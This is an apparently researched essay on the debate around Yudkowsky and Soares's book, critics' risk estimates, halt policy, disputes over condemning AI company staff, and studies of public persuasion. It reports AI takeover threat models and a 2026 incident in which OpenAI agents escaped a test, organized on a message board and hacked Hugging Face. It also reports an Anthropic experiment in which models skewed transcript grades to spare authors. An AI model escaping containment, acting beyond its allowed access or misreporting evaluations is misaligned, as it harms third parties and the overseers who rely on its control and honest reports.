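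Critics also question whether a misaligned superintelligence would win. Kraus points out that intelligence isn't the same as power. Companies and biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could read everything a stronger one writes. There might also be billions of other AI agents with reasons to stop any one system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, so they might conspire instead. Collier adds that the biologists she consulted were extremely skeptical that an AI could do the bioengineering in MIRI's stories without many slow real-world experiments.

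Kraus's third question is what will happen before superintelligence arrives. When the story opens, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Yet its makers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus finds this unrealistic because he thinks job losses, scams and smaller disasters would alarm people first, and governments would respond.

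Yudkowsky once told Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, and Kraus calls such confidence premature. But Kraus doesn't think skeptics have won, since even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### How a critic gets to 2.6%

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog rejects the claim itself. He divides the road to catastrophe into five steps, which Harms sets out in a second long reply:

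1. People build AI that could seize power: 90%.
2. Ordinary training fails to align it: 30%.
3. Better alignment methods fail too: 30%.
4. People don't catch it misbehaving and shut it down in time: 40%.
5. It is able to defeat humanity: 80%.

Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so he multiplies them:

0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 0.026

The figure is 2.6%, which he considers insanely high. He thinks misaligned AI is much more likely than a car accident to kill his readers, and he urges many of them to take jobs in alignment.

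Harms answers that this method can make almost anything look unlikely. People give middling odds to each step, forget there may be other routes to the same end, and don't update enough on each failure. He shows that the method can also make extinction look likely. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and someone thinks 99% sounds reasonable for each year. Humanity's chance of dying out is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

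Taking earlier failures into account changes the estimate a lot. If ordinary training and cleverer methods have both failed, alignment is probably hard and the developers may well be careless, which also makes a timely shutdown less likely. Raising steps 2, 3 and 4 to 60% each brings the total to about 16%. But Harms's objection isn't enough to justify MIRI's level of confidence. For a 95% chance of catastrophe once people have built the AI, the other four steps would have to average almost 99%.

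Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, similarly complained that Sable's success seemed to him to need a string of improbable events. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected and answered many reviews, replied that Sable tries many plans at once and keeps others in reserve (Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). This is a good answer, because any one detailed story about the future is unlikely, but Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that an AI would win somehow.

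### MacAskill, and an agreement that got lost

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, faults MIRI's claim and its effect on readers. He also thought the book's arguments were worse than he had expected, especially the parallels with evolution, and that it skipped the crucial period in which people could use somewhat-better-than-human AI to align its successors. In his short review, which more than 100,000 people saw on Twitter according to Bensinger, he called MIRI's proposed ban extremely unlikely to happen, potentially harmful, and a distraction from more practical plans.

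Bensinger read this as a call for governments to sit back and let companies race. MacAskill replied under Bensinger's post that this was not his view. He puts the chance of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and on a podcast he gave 1% to 10%. He wants to try "everything and the kitchen sink", including ways to slow AI down at the critical moment. He supports government monitoring of computing power and called the current situation crazy.

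MacAskill also argues that an imperfectly aligned AI might still be safe if it dislikes risk, because a deal with humans would be safer for it than a war. Bensinger answers that seizing control is sometimes the less risky option, since humans left in charge might build a more reckless rival. MacAskill's argument works while the AI is weak, but Bensinger's objection is about the period after that.

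Shlegeris, who also took part, was shocked that Bensinger had so badly misunderstood MacAskill. He agreed with Bensinger that claims much weaker than the book's title were enough to decide what to do. But he argued that reviewers were entitled to answer the strong claim because Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to emphasize it. Bensinger agreed, but said reviewers should still tell the public about the weaker claims they accept.

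MacAskill and Bensinger both have a point. MacAskill wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, but few people could have learned that from his review, and he accepted some of the criticism of its tone. But the book's title had made an argument about certainty likely, and he and Bensinger had that argument even though they agreed on several policies.

### Reviews written for everyone else

Some reviewers thought the warning was important but the book was poor. The Spectator called the argument urgent but "not well developed". Transformer's *Book Review* said that the book should be a wake-up call but is a chore to read. Marcus called it deeply flawed but agreed with a good deal of it: nobody has solved alignment, rogue AI is possible, and governments should be more concerned.

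Kelsey Piper thought most of this was beside the point. She wrote in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, an article for The Argument, that when a book says technology companies' plans will kill everyone, the only question that matters is whether it is correct.

Favorable reviews often disputed the certainty too. In his own review, *Book Review*, Mowshowitz agreed with the book's title, except that he would add "probably" before "dies". In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris was not persuaded by the thesis and suggested skipping the last part, on policy proposals. He still called the first two parts the best available explanation of the danger for a general audience and hoped more people would read them.

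These endorsements only slightly weaken the charge that overconfidence spoils the book for ordinary readers. Shlegeris said he couldn't judge how well the book would achieve its goals, and the other reviewers were mostly guessing about readers quite unlike themselves. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* is by someone a little closer to the intended audience, who reported that the book mostly supplied the simple, clear argument missing from earlier books. But this reviewer already knew of Yudkowsky's work and was posting on LessWrong.

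### What overconfidence might cost

MacAskill's main evidence for harm is a 2024 conversation in which he tried to persuade someone to fund AI safety. The potential donor took the danger very seriously and could have doubled all philanthropic spending on AI safety, but the talk was "a total misfire". The donor thought AI safety meant stopping AI, was sure that would never happen, and was annoyed to keep hearing an idea that seemed so dumb. MacAskill suspects that Yudkowsky's TIME article was a big factor.

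A donor of that size could matter more than many thousands of readers. But the donor rejected the demand for a halt, and MacAskill reports no complaint about the odds. Someone who put the odds at 20% and asked for the same halt might have annoyed the donor just as much.

MacAskill also feared that people might give up if they heard that only a decades-long worldwide ban could save them and thought such a ban was impossible. Zach Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on a trust that helps oversee Anthropic, worried that excessive confidence would lead people to dismiss the message and overlook other risks. Neither offered data on how readers react. MacAskill added that the risk of defeatism did not justify misleading anyone about one's views, and he was undecided about whether MIRI's message did more good than harm.

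*The title is reasonable*, by Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong writer who thinks the book's title is probably true, lists another complaint he had heard, that everyone who works on the danger will lose some credibility because of the book's overconfidence. The book's conditional claim can't cause this for a while, because nobody can refute it without building a superintelligence and surviving. But people remember titles better than conditions, and Soares has said he thinks it more likely than not that humanity doesn't have a decade. If AI has caused no great disaster by 2036, many people will conclude that the alarmists were wrong, and they may not distinguish Soares from researchers who put the risk at 10%.

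Critics can already point to one wrong prediction by Yudkowsky, that AI would go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time. It has spent years in between. Mowshowitz thinks the prediction was still closer to the truth than most people's, because he expects the gap to last years rather than decades. He also sees the extra time as a real source of hope.

Mowshowitz agrees that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident, but he thinks they should say what they believe. He suspects that many attacks on the book come from a fear of looking disreputable, and says opponents will in any case tie every AI safety group to the most extreme view they can find or invent. He adds that a startling claim starts a conversation in which other people can explain their milder views. In Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Book Review* (2025), Alexander says that the moderates and MIRI each sincerely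 believe what they say, and that each, "coincidentally", thinks its message makes better public relations. When he was advising on grants and asked MIRI why he should fund it over more polished groups, it answered "moral clarity".

Harms also defends the confidence by saying that Yudkowsky and Soares are arguing that everyone would die, not telling readers to be more than 90% confident of it. Their own pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. He thinks a non-expert who becomes equally pessimistic after reading one short book has made a mistake.

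This answers the charge that they are irrational, but it doesn't help them much as campaigners, because readers can't see from the title that they should believe it less firmly than its authors do. Outsiders also can't check how much years of failed research should affect someone's confidence. Other people have spent years on alignment and think extinction is much less likely, and Harms says that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

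### Does a halt follow at 10%?

MIRI can also reply that its confidence hardly matters to the policy. Bensinger writes that nobody would let their family board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. He cares far more about winning agreement on steps such as monitoring computing power than about whether the risk is 20%, 50% or higher. Mowshowitz similarly tells Marcus that anyone who thinks a superintelligence would have a large chance of defeating humanity should already oppose building one.

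The plane analogy is persuasive because passengers can easily take a later flight. Bensinger also considers a family for whom it is the last plane out of a war zone. They might board, though he says they should be desperate for a better option. Whether to board therefore depends on the alternatives as well as the odds.

The simplest comparison is between a halt that works and carrying on as before. About 8.3 billion people are alive. If a halt would cut the risk of extinction in half, then in expectation it would save about 415 million lives for someone who puts that risk at 10%, about 1 billion at 25%, and almost 4 billion at 95%. On a very pessimistic guess, the halt would last twenty years and delay medical advances that would have prevented a third of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, leading to about 400 million deaths. Even at 10%, the halt would save slightly more lives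 than that. MIRI would also exempt medical AI, with oversight, which should make the real number of deaths from delay much smaller.

People who care about future generations will give extinction even more weight. They should also give more weight to the chance that enforcing a halt worldwide turns into a lasting tyranny.

That calculation assumes the halt works. MacAskill warns that if the leading companies stop, others may catch up, so that more competitors are racing when development resumes. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a good halt leaves a 5% risk and a bad one leaves 40%. Someone who puts the risk without a halt at 10% has to be about 86% sure of getting the good one before a halt looks safer, twice as sure as someone who puts it at 25%. Researchers must also make real progress during the halt, or it only postpones the danger.

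A campaigner also has to decide whether to spend limited time on a halt or on smaller measures that are easier to win. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a campaign for smaller measures has a 50% chance of success and a campaign for a halt has a 2% chance.

| Risk if nothing changes | Risk after smaller measures | Risk after a halt | Expected gain from campaigning for smaller measures | Expected gain from campaigning for a halt |
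|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 30% | 0.50 points | 1.30 points |
| 25% | 20% | 7% | 2.50 points | 0.36 points |
| 25%, with little faith in smaller measures | 24.7% | 7% | 0.15 points | 0.36 points |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 1.00 points | 0.14 points |

The two people at 25% agree about the danger and about what a halt would do, but they should run different campaigns because they disagree about smaller measures. MIRI's policy therefore depends less on its 95% than on its belief that nothing short of a halt helps much. MacAskill noted that someone could logically believe in a 10% risk that only a moratorium can reduce, but said he knew nobody who did. He leans slightly toward thinking that faster progress now would be good, because society would become alert to the risks earlier and the most dangerous period might unfold more slowly.

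So at 10% it makes sense to want a halt that is likely to work, but not necessarily to campaign for one first. MIRI's smaller request, the "off switch", is easier to justify at low odds. MacAskill thinks being able to slow AI down later would be extremely valuable, and the off switch would mainly provide that ability.

### What 2026 changed

Events in 2026 count most against the critics' more reassuring claims. Collier had written that current techniques do a reasonably good job of preventing openly hostile behavior. That is less comforting after hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test and hacked another company, since an AI doesn't need to be hostile to do that. The agents also organized themselves on a message board, which counts against Kraus's hope that AI agents would keep one another in check. But they all belonged to one company, and agents from rival companies might not cooperate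 as readily.

Kraus's doubts about the Sable story have held up better. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so the world has reached the point where that story begins. Unlike Sable's makers, OpenAI was at least running a test, and outside investigators looked into what went wrong, but the company was slow to admit what had happened. The objection that a halt is politically impossible is also weaker now that people inside the AI companies have called for a possible slowdown.

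Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argued that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must come to want things. When the reviewer reposted the piece, he added that a recent report from Anthropic suggests AI may be starting to do so. In an experiment, models graded transcripts, and about 74% of their judgments were positive when they were told that a negative judgment would get the transcript's author punished, compared with 3% when they were told that a positive one would. The models seem to have graded to spare the author, though nobody had asked them to. That supports the claim that AI can acquire goals its makers didn't choose. But mercy is a very human motive, so the result also supports Collier's doubt that those goals will be alien.

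None of this shows whether a superintelligence would defeat humanity, or whether weaker AI could help align it in time. People did stop the OpenAI agents, and Collier can say she expects gradual progress to work this way, with systems misbehaving while they are still weak enough to stop and researchers learning from it. Bensinger can answer that the agents were not yet powerful enough to win.

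## The dispute over condemning AI companies

People who believe that AI companies are risking everyone's lives disagree about how harshly to criticize the people who work there. Some think MIRI's allies are much too polite to them. Others worry that harsh words will drive the most careful people out of the companies where they could do the most good.

### Whether to call people evil

One commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* agreed with Soares that people should state their fears bluntly, and wanted them to state their moral judgments just as bluntly. The commenter argued that people blame other people, not abstract forces such as runaway competition. A parent whose children are in danger denounces whoever threatens them and rallies others to punish that person. So, in the commenter's view, if someone warns that AI companies are endangering everyone's children but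 won't call anyone there evil, listeners will conclude that the warning isn't serious.

The commenter wanted the public to shun the people who lead, fund, staff and defend the AI industry, including the companies' safety researchers, whose work the commenter regarded as public relations. After a few months of shame and despair, they could redeem themselves by blowing the whistle on their employers and joining the fight against superintelligence. The commenter thought people who fear AI now hold back because many of them have friends, housemates or relatives at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

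This resembles Soares's claim that listeners notice when a speaker's story doesn't add up. But his definition of candor covers the danger, not who is to blame for it. A speaker who thinks AI researchers are mistaken but not wicked can decline to call them wicked without hiding anything.

Another commenter, TsviBT, was willing to stigmatize AI capabilities research as a field and to call a few individuals evil, such as anyone who endorses human extinction after reflection. But TsviBT objected to calling everyone who does something evil an evil person. In TsviBT's view, a rising researcher at an AI company is doing something evil but might not be an evil person, and calling that researcher evil is an escalation that closes off "lines of communication and gradual change". TsviBT argued that people tend to change their beliefs, friends and the story they tell about their lives a little at a time,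 and that public condemnation makes each small change harder, as well as making it harder for groups to negotiate.

The first commenter agreed that stigma would polarize people, and wanted it to. The commenter argued that AI capabilities had kept pulling further ahead of safety, even though developers and safety experts had been talking for a decade and well-meaning people had joined the companies to nudge them toward safety. Meanwhile, the companies were paying employees up to millions of dollars a year to ignore their qualms. The commenter thought campaigners should polarize people while they still had some leverage.

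A decade of failed persuasion is a reason to try something else, but it doesn't show that shame would work better. The plan also requires employees to join forces with the people who have just shamed them, and TsviBT thought condemnation would make that harder.

A commenter called Ben judged the employees about as harshly as anyone in the exchange but avoided the word "evil". Ben believes that most people at the big AI companies are "contributing to the worst atrocity in human history" and are morally responsible for it. When the first commenter asked why Ben used gentler terms, Ben replied that calling people evil marks them as untrustworthy and tells others to take away their power, so an accuser who turns out to be wrong can't just say "oops" and owes them something significant. Ben also said that a person who does something terrible at work may behave well in most other situations.

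Someone replied that Adolf Eichmann, who managed the logistics of the Holocaust, was apparently a good husband and father, but that it was still fair to call him evil. This answers Ben's second reason but not his first. An accuser who calls a project reckless can withdraw the charge later with much less harm to the people who worked on it.

### What MIRI says about the companies

In the same discussion, Soares called the situation "wacky and insane and reckless" because companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. He was gentler about his hypothetical developer who builds it anyway, calling that conduct "perhaps a bit cowardly". MIRI was harsher in its November advertisement, where it accused the companies of repeatedly breaking their safety commitments, but again it criticized the companies and not their employees.

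MIRI directs its main demand at governments, and the San Francisco march where Soares planned to speak called only for a conditional pause by companies. Neither demand would require one company to stop alone or every employee to quit.

MIRI's central claim is that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, no matter who builds it. If so, it hardly matters whether the most careful company builds it first, and it is hard to call any company trying to build it good. People who think a careful company might succeed care much more about which company is first.

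### Alexander's fallback

Scott Alexander made the case for keeping careful people in the race in an October 2026 essay, "Against SURA". The letters stand for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", his name for a view he thinks is spreading among people who worry about AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, which has three parts:

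- Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to go on without them.
- Employees who take alignment seriously should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is morally better than its competitors.
- Countries that take alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others, such as China, to keep racing.

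Alexander adds that SURA has no plan for what to do if the race continues. He doesn't attribute the view to MIRI in this definition, and the global halt that MIRI wants is close to what he wants most himself. He calls it Plan A, under which the world agrees to pause AI development. Plan C is his name for what remains if that fails. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, opposes Plan C. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes it in four steps:

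1. The companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and widen their lead over the rest as much as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up.

In Mowshowitz's summary of the essay, Plan A benefits from public awareness, educated politicians and technology for verifying a pause, while Plan C benefits from companies full of people who care about alignment. If those people quit, the publicity might help Plan A, but the companies they leave would be worse at Plan C. Alexander thinks Plan A is the best option but probably won't happen, so a large share of humanity's chances depends on Plan C. He also thinks SURA makes Plan A less likely.

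Leave that last claim aside, and suppose that a campaign to make employees quit raises the chance of Plan A from 10% to 12%, while cutting the chance of surviving Plan C by a tenth. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving under Plan A, the invented figures work out as follows:

| Chance of surviving Plan C | Overall chance of survival without the campaign | Overall chance of survival with the campaign |
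|---|---|---|
| 50%, falling to 45% | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| 5%, falling to 4.5% | 13.5% | 14.8% |

Two people can agree about everything the campaign would do and still disagree about whether to run it. Someone who thinks Plan C has an even chance of working should oppose the campaign, while someone with roughly MIRI's view of alignment should support it, because on that view there is little left to lose.

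Two other bloggers defended parts of Alexander's position. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argued that safety takes money and time, and that only a company with a lead has room to monitor its training closely or delay when something looks risky. If the leaders paused now, he wrote, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he is much less worried than most people in this dispute. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of the company.

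Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that someone who fears extinction won't slow Anthropic or Google DeepMind at all by turning down an alignment job. Plenty of talented engineers want to work there, so an equally good one who doesn't care about extinction will take it. Halberstadt recommends that people who fear extinction take the job and publicly name in advance what would make them resign. In Halberstadt's view, their resignation, especially if coordinated with colleagues, would then have far more influence than a refusal to apply.

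But the last point also helps the other side, because it means insiders who quit loudly can accomplish something. The argument about replacements is also weaker for senior researchers, who are harder to replace than new recruits. Halberstadt reports a different complaint from some critics of alignment work at these companies. They think companies can't release a model until it behaves acceptably, so this work speeds them up without making superintelligence any safer.

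### The replies to Alexander

Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A may well fail and that people should prepare for that, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts SURA harms Plan C much. He thinks the actions in dispute often help both plans, though not equally, and he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help Plan C on balance. He also argues that the world should prepare for both plans, but that any one person or group doesn't have to. Duleba had defended MIRI's bluntness in much the same way.

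He also thinks people can obviously raise awareness by quitting a major AI company and sounding the alarm. Jacob Coxon did this in September 2026, when he left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, thinks Alexander chose a weak version of a unilateral pause to attack. Irving (2026) describes a better one in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. A leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. It moves people to alignment and to its existing products instead of firing them. If others don't follow,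 it resumes training.

This addresses much of Alexander's worry, since the company keeps its staff and can rejoin the race. But it loses some of its lead while it waits, and a supporter of Plan C would want to know how long the wait would last and how large the lead was at the start.

Irving argues that it is no easier to get a company to promise that it will pause once its rivals do. To keep that promise, the company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really stopped or are about to, and companies seldom act on such evidence. The same difficulty applies to the second step of Plan C, when the leading companies have to recognize the critical moment and trust one another to stop with the most powerful technology in history almost within reach.

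Buterin, who has admired Alexander since he was a teenager, objects to Plan C on moral grounds, drawing on one of Alexander's own essays. In it, Alexander distinguished weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence, from weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate. Buterin thinks Plan C is the first kind, because it amounts to arguing that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good guys, and that we should therefore build it first. He thinks this is functionally the same as the plan of the American technologists who openly want their country to dominate AI, only in a wiser and more careful tone. People on both sides of a conflict usually think they are the good guys, so both sides would apply a rule that the good guys should race to themselves.

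Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. Alexander acknowledges some risk that those companies will fail to agree. His reply clarifies his ranking but does not refute Buterin's main point, since the companies would have to race before reaching the second-choice pause. Pace finds Alexander's position deeply distasteful, but says he doesn't want to win the argument by the number of essays against it.

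### The statement on Anthropic

On November 10, 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described the dispute as a choice between convincing developers to stop advancing capabilities and keeping those considered most responsible in the lead (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*). Eight days later, the Center led a public attack on Anthropic, the company best known for presenting itself as responsible.

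*The MisAnthropic Statement* came out the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The statement's signatories say Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public.

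The Center's announcement made more specific charges. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, the Center accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills and of abandoning, in February 2026, its commitments to pause unilaterally. Followers of Plan C and supporters of SURA would judge the second charge differently. A company that pauses alone may lose its lead, so dropping the promise could make sense under Plan C. For SURA's supporters, who think nobody should be racing, the promise was one of the better reasons to trust Anthropic.

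The signatories disagree about much else in AI. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. The leaders of PauseAI signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Another signatory, Thomas Wolf, co-founded Hugging Face, which OpenAI's runaway agents had hacked that summer. Gary Marcus, who called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* deeply flawed, signed alongside Soares, who did so as president of MIRI. By November 24 there were more than 1,000 signatures.

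Only a limited text could have drawn such a broad coalition. In it, the signatories don't mention extinction, call for a halt or tell anyone to quit. They condemn Anthropic but not its employees, and they don't compare it with its rivals, so a person could sign while believing that it is the least dangerous company in the race. The wording is much milder about the danger than what Soares says elsewhere. Signing it is consistent with his own standard of candor, because everyone who reads his name there can find out that he expects superintelligence to kill them.

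The Center for AI Safety's role is more surprising. Its guide to talking about AI recommends a gentle approach, far from an accusation timed for a company's first day on the stock market. However, the guide is about winning over individuals, and this was a public warning about a powerful company. The Center also understated its part at first. It wrote in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" a coalition, but six days later it said in its newsletter that it had led the effort.

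Anyone who accepts Alexander's argument has a reason not to sign the statement, because it would weaken a company that Plan C may depend on if it persuaded alignment researchers to avoid Anthropic. Alexander, Mowshowitz and Shlegeris are not among the roughly 90 people named on the statement's website, and neither are Yudkowsky and Bourgon. Their absence doesn't mean they refused, because the site names fewer than a tenth of the signatories.

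## Evidence on whether blunt warnings persuade the public

Both sides in these disputes base most of their claims about how people react to hearing that AI may kill everyone on conversations at dinners and meetings or on hunches. Researchers have measured some of these reactions. The most relevant studies test messages similar to MIRI's, but none compares MIRI's message with a milder version.

### Extinction headlines and other worries

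Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, with short lead texts, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. A second read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing consistent across topics.

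The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, their ratings were 0.28 points higher than the control group's in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. These differences are 6% to 7% of the scale's range, a modest effect for a minute or two of reading.

Reading about extinction from AI did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. People in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, regardless of what they had read.

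The experiments are good evidence against the charge of distraction, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. They bear less directly on MIRI, because the headlines had no speaker for readers to trust or distrust and did not come with a demand for a halt. Individuals can also worry about two things at once more easily than a legislature can work on two bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments leave open how extinction talk affects funding, regulators' attention and the agendas of institutions. They also leave open Soares's opposite worry, that time spent discussing bioweapons with an official takes away from time to discuss superintelligence.

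Explaining the risk may persuade people more than a headline does. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson describes a small pilot study in which people read a three-minute article on superintelligence. The article used the researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of humanity as a child who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. Afterward, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are probably too high, because people who have just read an article for a researcher can usually guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

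### A Harvard audience before and after

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing MIRI's message. It compares the answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after a public talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was the speaker, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated.

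They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. This question falls between the book's conditional claim and an overall forecast, because it assumes that nobody stops the companies but not that the companies build superintelligence.

After the event, 29 people gave a higher probability, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same answer. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. That sounds like a jump of 20 points, but the average rose only from about 51% to 57%. People who knew little about the subject moved most:

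| Familiarity with the subject beforehand | People | Gave a higher probability | Gave a lower probability | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The top row is encouraging for MIRI, which wrote the book for newcomers. But these newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and the median answer in the room was already about 50% before Soares spoke. In 2023, AI researchers' median answer to a similar question was 5%, though they were not asked to assume that companies would go unimpeded. The result in the last row depends on two people who changed their minds.

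The study had no control group and no follow-up, and the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just applauded. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they disliked what they heard, the real shift was smaller.

Soares spoke for only about 13 minutes of the hour. Kestin spent the next 35 putting counterarguments to him, collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety, and then the audience asked questions. The audience therefore heard a blunt claim in a setting that invited objections, which is much of what Shlegeris had asked for. Most of them did not come to share Soares's confidence. Afterward, 65% put the danger at 40% or higher, compared with 57% before. Few newcomers seem to have made the mistake Harms warned against, of becoming as pessimistic as the book's authors after a brief introduction.

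Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. They didn't ask whether anyone now wanted a halt.

### What would make people act

People can believe a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They ran the survey in October 2025, a month after the book came out. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas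 people who rate messages one by one tend to rate them all highly.

Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about extinction ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start from harms people already recognize. They single out the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a message that may catch people's attention but then lead most of them to dismiss it.

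This is the strongest evidence against leading with extinction, but a ranking shows only how messages compare with each other. A message could rank last and still move people, and the extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did move people. Each theme also had only three messages, so one weak message could greatly lower its result. A line about an AI therapist who made a patient doubt what was real lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. In focus groups, people who cared a great deal about jobs rarely connected the issue to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain, which makes concern about jobs a weak basis for a petition.

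The ranking also leaves out what the petition would ask for. Duleba's main argument was that only extinction can justify a worldwide ban, and someone who signs because of jobs may be satisfied with a retraining program. But Trippenbach and colleagues expect outrage over present harms, such as suicides linked to chatbots, to produce safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which governments could later use against larger dangers. Those measures would still fall well short of a halt, and Trippenbach and colleagues admit that such a campaign could stall at age limits for chatbots.

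In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a newcomer proposed opening with jobs, deepfakes and concentrated power, then raising extinction once people were listening. A former PauseAI organizer replied that they had tried something similar when they shared the group's material with 80,000 artists, and got no response. The organizer still wasn't sure why the appeal had failed, but thought that success would have pointed the group in the wrong direction anyway, and the newcomer partly came around to this view.

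The organizer's experience and the message test conflict less than they seem to. PauseAI recruited on art and copyright, which were not among the six themes tested, and Trippenbach and colleagues measured what people said would move them, not what they then did. The organizer also gave no recruitment figures for the period after PauseAI began to put extinction first, so we know only that one alternative failed, not whether leading with extinction worked. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that, at least for now, protests against future superintelligence "can only rally so many people". Its example is a demand that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else does too. People could be staying away because that demand is conditional or because it concerns a future technology.

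### An accident as an argument

Trippenbach and colleagues explain their result partly with terror management theory, the idea that people reminded of their own death defend their existing beliefs and push the reminder away. They concede that they have no direct evidence of this happening with AI. They also discuss an apparent counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They argue that nuclear war was not abstract to its viewers, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

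If that is right, people can take a deadly threat seriously once they have seen something like it. They had that chance in the summer of 2026, when the research firm Engagious was running dial tests, in which people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. It held separate sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, one in late July and one in August.

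In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. By the second round, the full story of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face had come out, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with it. Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now sounded real.

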